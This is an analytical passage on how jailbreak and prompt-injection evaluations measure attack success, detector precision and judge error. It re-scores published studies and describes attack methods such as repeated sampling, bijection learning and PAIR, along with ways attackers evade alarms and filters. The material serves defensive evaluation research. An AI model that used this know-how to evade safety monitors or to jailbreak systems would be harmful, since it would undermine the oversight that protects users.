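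Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with *a* = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. The figures imply the following error rates:

| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
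| Second system | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.76 + 0.84) ÷ 2 = 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

The judge is lenient towards attacks on the first system and stricter on the second, so a difference in judging looks like a 14-point difference in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this error with other models.

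A tester who knows the judge's error rates on each system can solve the equation for the true rate:

*a* = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then have a value of 0.5. This works only for a single attempt per goal, and only if someone has checked the judge separately on each system, preferably against human labels.

Over many attempts, false positives accumulate in the same way as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that picking from many answers can amplify them. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones, then with 50 independent attempts per goal, the judge would mark 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, of the goals as successes.

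Judge errors can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks really succeed and the detector flags 9 of them, so 1% of attacks succeed undetected. The judge labels all 10 correctly but also labels 5% of the 90 failed attacks as successes, which adds about 4.5. If the detector correctly does not flag these, the measured undetected success rate is about 5.5%.

### What two separate rates leave open

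Even with a perfect judge, an ASR and a detection rate don't determine how often attacks succeed undetected. If 100 attempts have an ASR of 40% and a detection rate of 80%, then 40 succeed and 20 raise no alarm. Those 20 could all be failures, all be successes, or be a mix of both, so the undetected success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

The general limits are:

Lowest possible rate = ASR − detection rate, or 0 if that is negative

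Highest possible rate = ASR or 1 − detection rate, whichever is smaller

| ASR | Detection rate | Lowest | If success and detection are independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 2% | 99% | 0% | 0.02% | 1% |

The limits are useful at the extremes. A defender can reject the product in the second row without further detail. But in the middle of the range, a system can be better on both published rates and still let more attacks succeed undetected. A system with an ASR of 20% and a detection rate of 90% may let 10% of attacks succeed undetected, if every attack it misses succeeds. The system in the first row, with twice the ASR and a lower detection rate, may let no attacks succeed undetected.

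The limits also require both rates to come from the same attempts on the same system, with a detector that does not block attempts. If the ASR comes from one benchmark and the detection rate from another, the limits do not apply to either benchmark.

Biswas directly measured how often injections both worked and went undetected for ProtectAI-v2, another detector that reads incoming text. The detector missed 68% of the injected documents, and 41% of the injections worked on Qwen2.5-7B. Those two rates alone would allow an undetected success rate anywhere from 9% to 41%. The measured rate was 26%, close to the 28% from multiplying 41% by 68%, because the detector is not much better or worse at catching the attacks that work. For AgentShield, whose alarms concentrate on successful attacks, multiplying would overstate the undetected share roughly sevenfold, and a buyer can't know in advance which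 kind of detector is on offer.

The missing piece is the detection rate among successful attacks. The overall detection rate mixes it with the rate among failures:

Overall detection rate = ASR × rate among successes + (1 − ASR) × rate among failures

When most attacks fail, the overall detection rate depends mainly on how often the detector flags failed attacks. In the earlier hypothetical test, the detector flagged 30% of the 20 successes and 67.5% of the 80 failures, which gives 60% overall. Suppose the developer makes the model more resistant, so that only 10 attacks in 100 succeed, but doesn't change the detector. The overall detection rate rises to about 64%, although the detector still catches only 30% of successful attacks. A tester could raise the overall rate further by adding crude attacks that are easy to spot and never succeed.

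With the rate among successes, no limits are necessary:

Undetected success rate = ASR × (1 − detection rate among successes)

### When an alarm ends the attack

So far in this analysis, an alarm has had no consequences for the attacker, but often it should. A company can close an account or block a sender after detecting one attempt, which prevents all the later ones.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding undetected and a 30% chance of raising an alarm that stops the attacker in time. In the remaining 69% of cases, nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The attacker can win on the first attempt, or on the second after one uneventful attempt, and so on:

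0.01 + 0.69 × 0.01 + 0.69² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.69) = 0.01 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 3.2%

In general:

Attacker's chance of winning first = undetected success rate ÷ (undetected success rate + detection rate)

The same attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if there are no consequences. When there are consequences, the contest lasts only about three attempts on average, so the attempt budget hardly matters.

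The ranking of two systems can depend on whether an alarm ends the attack. For example, a second system might have twice the undetected success rate, 2%, and a detection rate of 80%. If alarms have no consequences, the second system is clearly worse, since the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If alarms end the attack, it is slightly better, since the attacker's chance of succeeding is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%.

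How much the alarms help depends on whether the attacker stays out. An attacker who can open 30 new accounts, each with a 3.2% chance of success, is back to about a 63% chance overall. Those accounts allow roughly 100 attempts in total, each as likely to work as it would be without the alarms. The alarms only force the attacker to get a new account about every three attempts, which is a serious obstacle if an account requires a verified identity but a trivial one if it requires only an email address.

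Late alarms also weaken the result. If 2 of the 30 percentage points are attacks that do their damage before the alarm, the attacker succeeds in 0.03 ÷ 0.31 of cases, or 9.7%. An alarm may also trigger only a limited response. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests of Argus, for example, each session allows a limited number of interventions, and an attack can still succeed once they have been used up.

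The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the two rates stay constant, and neither assumption is safe. Lohn (2025) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that large automated attacks today tend to succeed every time or fail every time against a given target, because they repeat one technique. If a technique always works on one target in 100 and never on the others, 100 repetitions against a random target have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent.

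The error goes the other way when attackers learn. They may learn from each failure what works or what sets off the alarm, so their chance of success rises and their chance of being detected falls. The defender may learn too, and an alarm about one attacker can lead to a fix that stops others.

Lohn models an attacker who faces several defences in turn and never has to break the same one twice. The main example has 15 defences. Each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. According to Lohn, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is less than 5%.

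That figure appears to be much too low. The calculation assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, 285, and almost nobody stays undetected for that long. Some attackers need far fewer, and the formula for winning first allows for this variation. On each attempt, the attacker breaks the current defence undetected with probability 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%, and is caught with probability 5%. The attacker therefore gets past each defence 49% of the time, and past all 15 about once in 48,000 tries. Among 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. Lohn's broader conclusion, that a few more defences can offset a huge increase in attackers, still holds. With 30 defences, the chance would drop to less than one in 20,000.

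### How many alarms are real

An alarm can only end an attack if someone acts on it, and people stop acting on alarms that are nearly always false. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. It depends on the TPR, the FPR and the base rate *b*. Real alarms make up TPR × *b* of all cases, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − *b*), so:

Precision = TPR × *b* ÷ (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

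If a detector has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 1%, and one case in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 cases include 100 attacks, and the detector flags 98 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

Catching the last two attacks would barely change that figure, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether the alarms are usable.

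*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument to computer security long before language models. It considers a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that flags every intrusion record needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when such an alarm went off.

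Axelsson assumed his intrusion counts, but the arithmetic holds for any numbers and affects current detectors. For example, one detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has a precision of 89% when one input in ten is an attack, but 7% when one in 1,000 is.

Summary scores that ignore the base rate hide low precision when attacks are rare. A common one is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6% when 2% of cases are attacks.

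The share of cases without an alarm that are harmless is also misleading. In the example with 100,000 cases, it is 99.998%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

Defenders rarely know the base rate of attacks, and attackers can change it suddenly by starting a campaign. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfake fraud, therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. An agent could similarly reserve its strictest checks for payments and outgoing mail, but it would then need another defence against attacks that cause harm through other actions.

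### Weighing misses against false alarms

Low precision isn't always a reason to reject a detector. Ten false alarms for each real one may be a bargain if each takes a minute to dismiss and the real one prevents a large theft. In 2001, Gaffney and Ulvila proposed comparing intrusion detectors by expected cost, which they developed further in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003). If responding to a false alarm costs 1 and failing to respond to an attack costs *C*, the expected cost per case is:

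Expected cost = (1 − *b*) × FPR + *C* × *b* × (1 − TPR)

The main example uses a simulated Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. One detector can run at a strict threshold, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.002%, or at a looser one, with a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 0.015%. If a miss costs as much as 500 false alarms, the looser threshold is better, with an expected cost per session equal to about 0.009 false alarms, compared with 0.013 for the strict one. If a miss costs only ten false alarms, the strict threshold is better. The two break even when a miss costs about 17 false alarms.

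The best threshold, and possibly the best product, therefore depends on the defender's costs. Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the false-alarm rate alone can rank detectors. The area covers every possible threshold, including many that no defender would use. The cost formula also shows when a detector is not worth using. With a cost ratio of 500, once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion costs less than acting only on this detector's alarms.

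The formula needs some changes for attacks on AI agents. It counts the full cost for every attack the detector misses, but many missed injections do nothing because the model doesn't follow them. Replacing 1 − TPR with the undetected success rate would fix this. The formula also assumes that an alarm comes before any damage and that the response works at once, so successful attacks with late alarms would need their own cost. The hardest part is estimating *C*. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest starting from industry surveys but prefer an organisation's own records, and few organisations probably have many records of hijacked agents yet.

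### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers who attack image classifiers have combined success and detection in one measure since at least 2021. Their attacks make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose and the detector raises no alarm. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags N% of ordinary pictures, and call the resulting success rate SR@N.

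One defence's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded against it. Bryniarski and colleagues used a stronger attack and reached an SR@5 of 100%. They also reported SR@50, an extreme case in which the detector rejects half of all legitimate pictures. Fixing the FPR stops a defence from looking strong merely because it flags almost everything.

SR@N is the undetected success rate at a stated FPR, which is most of what a defender of an AI agent needs. The usual FPR of 5% would have to be lower, however, because if one case in 1,000 were an attack, the detector's precision would be at most 2%. It is also harder to decide what counts as success in language-model tests than in image tests, where a picture's label either matches the attacker's choice or doesn't.

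Bryniarski and colleagues point out that an SR@5 of 94% can mean that the attack fools the classifier 94% of the time and never raises an alarm, or that it fools the classifier every time and raises an alarm 6% of the time. The difference hardly matters at such high rates, but it can matter a great deal at low rates if alarms end the attack. A defender who can act on alarms therefore needs the detection rate as well.

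## Experiments that re-score and re-run jailbreaks

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups re-scored published jailbreak attacks with different judges, or re-ran them with more attempts or different settings. Attack success rates (ASRs) often changed by tens of percentage points, and some rankings reversed.

### The same attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tests eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The 50 harmful requests come from AdvBench, a widely used collection. Three judges assess the results:

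- The keyword judge passes any answer that contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- The classifier, a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives an answer a risk score and passes it if the score is above 0.5.
- The rubric judge is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows StrongREJECT's grading instructions. It also passes scores above 0.5.

The table combines the three models, so each rate covers 150 cases.

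| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, which revises the prompt over several rounds | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception, which uses a fictional frame | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack (unchanged request) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation scores highest of the eight attacks under the keyword judge and the classifier, but lowest under the rubric judge, where it does worse than sending the request unchanged. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers pass the keyword test because they contain no refusal. The classifier passed 40 of the 50, so at least 21 of the answers it passed gave the attacker nothing useful.

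The classifier finds no successes at all for DeepInception, so it isn't simply more lenient than the rubric judge. The judges may use different definitions of success or handle fiction differently. They also did not always assess the same answer. When an attack produced several answers, a separate scoring model chose one for the classifier, while the rubric judge graded them all and kept the highest score.

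The rubric judge also has problems. On Vicuna, it gave the persuasion attack full marks for all 50 requests. StrongREJECT instructs judges to choose the higher score when unsure, and the attack had five chances per request. The judge, Qwen3-30B, had also written the persuasive prompts, so it was grading the results of its own work. Without independent human labels, the study can show that the judges disagree but usually not which one is right.

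Changing the judge can also reverse which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the ASR was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict, and if it refuses to grade harmful text, the missing verdicts will tend to be for successful jailbreaks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers (3%). Of these, 197 came from a single attack, and 152 of those turned out to be successful jailbreaks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered that attack's ASR by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence affected.

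### More attempts, different winners

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the settings controlling how a model chooses its words but leaves the request unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request.

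Chouldechova and colleagues show that these two figures measure different things. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge evaluated that one. GCG ran 500 search steps and then drew a single answer. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers works, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single answer works. The extra answers alone could explain a gap of this size.

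A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the texts it produced during its search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested this test but did not run it, so their analysis does not show which attack is stronger. They instead tested whether the settings themselves make the model more vulnerable, using the same 100 requests and drawing 49 answers under each setting.

On the 13B model, the ASR for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under nearly every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At a low temperature, many requests had almost no chance of success. A higher temperature gave more of them a small chance, which added up over 49 tries, but it also lowered the chances of many others, so the average barely moved. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came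 from combining random settings with many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the unchanged request. *JailbreakRadar* compares 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline sends the unchanged request only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.31. When Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6.

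The 0.83 is a poor estimate of harm. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers them has not failed. The judge also differed from the one in *JailbreakRadar*, so the comparison with 0.88 is approximate. A temperature of 2.0 can make a model write nonsense, which gives a judge many chances to err. But the 17 methods were tested on the same questionable requests and also had many tries, so their scores are weak evidence that they work much better than simply repeating the request.

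*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeats this kind of test with more clearly harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, which runs models locally. The researchers asked Llama 2-7B each of the 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, the ASR was 0% by all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% by the keyword judge, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the ASR at about 42%, which is subjective but close to the rubric judge's figure.

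All three rates are higher than the best result of any of the eight attacks on the same model with the same judge (92%, 60% and 30%). The attacks had at most 25 answers per request from the model, so this comparison is not equal either. But it shows why a new attack needs a baseline in which the unchanged request gets as many tries. The gap between 100% and 50% also matters, because some answers that passed the keyword test were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

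The same paper changes the number of tries for two attacks on Vicuna, with the rubric judge throughout:

| Test | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% (up to 25 answers) | 32% (1 answer) |
| Revised | 16% (up to 5 answers) | 66% (5 answers) |

Rewriting, which repeatedly rephrases the request, goes from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. The smaller number of answers may not explain the whole drop, because the revised version also had fewer starting points. It ran one search, while the original ran five separate ones.

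With only 50 requests, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small differences between attacks mean little. These two gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of requests, although the researchers did not repeat the full runs. A bigger limitation is that the models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023 and are far smaller than the systems companies now sell. The results show that the number of tries can decide a ranking, but not how often repeated tries would jailbreak a current commercial model.

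### Many settings of one attack

Even with a fixed judge and fixed requests, the same attack can be run in different versions. Maple and colleagues varied the settings of two attacks. They tested nine versions of PAIR, combining three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. They also tested 36 versions of bijection learning, which teaches a model a simple code and then uses it for the request. They ran every version on the same 100 HarmBench requests and used the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

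They propose two measures to accompany the best ASR. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version works. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best version is above the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

A VSM of 0 means that all versions do equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best result is exceptional.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Union coverage | VSM |
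|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

A single ASR can mislead readers in two directions. The figure of 81% greatly overstates how well a typical version of bijection learning works on Mistral-7B. It also understates the danger from an attacker who tries all the versions, since for every request at least one version works. Maple and colleagues therefore want researchers to use what they call distributional reporting, which means publishing the ASR of every version tested, along with the mean, the VSM and the union coverage.

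Maple and colleagues argue that the best ASR isn't enough, even though a capable attacker will use the best version, because that attacker can also switch versions when one fails. A defender who fixes only the best version may leave the others working. Reporting union coverage takes little extra work because researchers who report a best version have usually run several already. Readers can't calculate it from a paper's separate ASRs because they can't tell whether two versions succeeded on the same requests.

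I would be cautious about using either measure for ranking, because union coverage rewards extra tries and the VSM depends on which versions the authors include.

Union coverage needs a control for the number of tries. With one round of revision, the three PAIR templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24% on Mistral-7B, and at least one of them worked on 48% of requests. Three independent tries with those success rates would work at least once on 49% of requests. The templates may suit different requests, as Maple and colleagues conclude, or the higher coverage may come only from having more tries. Running the best template three times would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include this test.

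The VSM can change a lot depending on which versions are tested. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 versions of bijection learning never worked. The six best-performing versions share one setting and have a mean ASR of 65.7%, so testing only those would give a VSM of 0.19 instead of 0.80. That setting leaves all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so the request is effectively in plain text. Without an ASR for the unmodified requests, it is hard to know how much of the 81%, if any, comes from the attack.

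### Judges compared with people

Human labels can help determine which judge to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* runs six published judges on two collections of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it contains more borderline cases. Five of the judges need a general language model, and the study uses the same one for all five, so differences between them come mainly from their instructions and procedures.

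JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. It agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier agreed on 88.3% of JailbreakQR. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people noticeably less often.

High agreement with human labels is less impressive when most attacks fail. People labelled only 73 of the 330 answers in JailMeter-Eva as successes, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with them 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge agreed 85.5% of the time. Its published precision and accuracy imply that it labelled 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. That gives an ASR of 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%. The two kinds of error largely cancel out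 here, but they might not on another attack or model.

Even the best judge makes too many errors for tests that allow many attempts per request. JADES marked 3.9% of the failed attacks in JailMeter-Eva as successful. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark 86% of requests as jailbroken after 50 harmless answers to each. The real figure would probably be lower, since plain refusals are easier to judge and errors on similar answers tend to be correlated.

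JailbreakQR was introduced in the same work as JADES, and JailMeter-Eva also came with one of the six judges, so each collection's labels may share assumptions about success with its judge. This is less of a concern for JADES, which did best on both collections. The study also counts partial successes as successes in its yes-or-no comparison on JailbreakQR, and a stricter rule could change the results.

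*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from 6,642 human labels. Across five attacks on four open models, it finds that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, do little better than chance. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of attack and model.

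The two studies differ in which answers people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only the answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and they found 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. The other judges were therefore tested on answers that a similar judge had already flagged, mostly wrongly, without the many easy refusals. Their near-random accuracy applies to such answers and not to all the answers in a typical test. It is still relevant to ASRs, because an attack that samples thousands of answers and stops at the first one flagged will often end on an answer of this kind.

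One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, does this with up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the first judge missed, which nobody labelled. It can also lower the ASR too much when a request has several flagged answers, because only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request for this reason.

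Adding more judges may not help. For some requests, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong according to the human labels. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace checking a sample by hand, including some answers the judges rejected.

### What a standard benchmark can fix

Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench remove some of these differences. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that this is practical. They used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's. The new ASRs averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

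Larger differences in both directions cancel out in that average. The typical gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. The procedure also favours higher rates, because an attack that fell more than ten points short got another round of debugging, while one that overshot did not.

Details that a paper leaves out can matter more than the choice of benchmark. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the attack's paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. A researcher who rebuilds a rival's attack from its description may therefore considerably underestimate its success rate, making a new attack look better by comparison.

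The team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of 9.1%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. These differences would be much less clear from separate papers that used different requests and judges.

Even in the shared setup, each attack kept its own settings and number of tries, which may explain part of any difference between attacks. GPT-4o was also one of the ten models attacked, so it judged its own answers.

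A shared judge can still make uneven errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from HarmBench, whose creators found that the measured ASR falls as models write longer answers, so they held the length constant. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless, so the judge's errors probably depend on length. Holding the length constant makes the rates more consistent but does not correct the judge's errors.

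### The same attacks with a filter

None of these experiments records whether a detector would have raised an alarm. This matters most for the tests with many tries, because a company that acts on alarms could close the account long before the hundredth copy of an openly harmful request. We don't know how much of the 50% ASR from repeated asking would remain if accounts were closed that early.

Alarms could also change which attack is the most dangerous. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks with filters that check both the request and the answer. They report the ASR without a filter and, separately, the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that neither check flags. The table shows four of the attacks on Mistral-7B with the LlamaGuard filter. Its last column applies the limits from the formal analysis to the two published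 rates.

| Attack | ASR without a filter | Pass rate | Possible undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 13% | 11–13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 9% | 3–9% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 26% | 0–26% |

The attack with the highest ASR never gets past this filter. DrAttack has the lowest ASR of the four, but it could be the most dangerous if most of the attempts that pass the filter also work, or harmless if they all fail. Xin and colleagues define a successful attack as one that produces a harmful answer and passes both checks, but these two columns do not show how often an attempt does both.

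When a filter blocks what it detects, applying the judge after the filter measures how often attacks succeed undetected. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% with no defence and 3% with a guard model that blocks suspicious requests. The 3% is an undetected success rate because the judge assessed what got through. Five of the six other safeguards left the ASR within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

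For monitors that only raise alarms, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports the ASR together with the alarm rate, the false positives and the detection rate among jailbreaks that worked. The re-scoring studies lack that last rate. The detection rate still depends on the judge, Llama Guard 3, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts.

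## Experiments that re-score attacks on agents

A test of indirect prompt injection has more steps than a jailbreak test, and an error at any step can make the count of successful attacks wrong. The planted instructions, or payload, may never reach the agent. The attacker may want the agent to use a tool that the user's task also needs. An agent that fails at everything may also look secure.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the independent researcher Animesh Shaw measured how much such mistakes matter. Shaw audited an existing injection benchmark, found four defects, and built a corrected test program. Shaw then used the program's records to score the same runs under both the faulty and the corrected rules.

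| Defect | Faulty version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads silently left out | 4 of 43 delivered | 43 of 43 delivered |
| Success judged by the tool's name alone | ASR of 21.7% | ASR of 1.2% |
| Unrelated failures blamed on the defence | 10.3% false rejections | 6.7% false rejections |
| No record of individual runs | Only overall percentages | Every run saved |

### Payloads that never arrive

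The audited program planted a payload only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 payloads (91%) never reached the agent, but the program still ran those scenarios and counted them as attacks.

Missing payloads would normally lower the ASR, because the agent has no injected instructions to follow. In this benchmark they could raise or lower it, because all the scenarios shared one environment that already contained a crude payload, and the agent encountered that same injection dozens of times.

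Even a correctly planted payload may go unread. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps and recorded whether each planted text reached the agent. In runs that combined an injection with three other hazards, the injection reached the agent 56.0% of the time on average. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs, which measures the risk in that setting, and in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it, which measures how well the models resist. More capable models also read more of the planted texts, so a weak model can have a low ASR only because it didn't get far enough to read the injection.

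*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) moved payloads from the first tool result an agent reads to later ones, in 20 scenarios. Between the first and third results, each step cut the odds of a successful attack by about two-thirds, mainly because tasks ended before the agent reached the payload, rather than because the agent became more resistant. Each step added three or four scenarios in which the agent never encountered the payload.

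Some defences work by keeping the payload from reaching the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides the untrusted parts of a web page from the agent, and none of the attacks in its test succeeded. Those runs should count in the defence's favour, whereas Shaw's 39 missing payloads should not count at all. To separate the two cases, a tester has to record whether the payload was in place, whether the agent read it and, if not, why.

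### Tool calls that serve both sides

The second defect Shaw found had the largest measured effect on ASR. The audited program counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's task needed the same tool. Shaw applied this rule to 258 attack runs and got 56 successes (21.7%). When Shaw checked the details passed to the tool, only 3 (1.2%) remained. All these runs come from Shaw's corrected program, because the audited one had saved none. The 21.7% is therefore what the faulty rule would have produced for those runs, not a previously published figure.

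Shaw calls this an eighteen-fold inflation, but that ratio rests on only three real successes, and one more would have cut it to about fourteen. The error rate is more informative. The rule counted 53 of 255 failed attacks, or 21%, as successes. If half of all attacks had worked, the same error rate would have raised the ASR only from 50% to about 60%. Judging by tool name therefore inflates the ASR most in tests of resistant models, where nearly all the apparent successes can be false.

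The size of the error also depends on the benchmark. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into pictures before the model sees it, and scored runs on the AgentDojo benchmark by two rules. The strict rule counted only runs that achieved the attacker's exact goal. The relaxed rule also counted attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing details, such as a transfer to the wrong account. Across ten models, the relaxed rule raised the attack success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points for text and 6.2 for pictures. These increases are smaller than Shaw's 20.5 points, probably because even the relaxed rule counts only attempts at the attacker's action, not ordinary work for the user.

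Partly successful attacks are harder to classify than fully successful ones. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to the same 14,560 agent runs. The first judge counted 819 full successes and the second counted 772, but the first counted only 298 cases of partial compliance while the second counted 1,060. If partial compliance counts as success, the ASR is about 8% with the first judge and 13% with the second.

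Web agents often start to follow an attack but don't complete it. In *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Counting engagement as success would roughly triple the ASR. Engagement is still worth reporting separately, since it can lead the agent to pages that the attacker controls.

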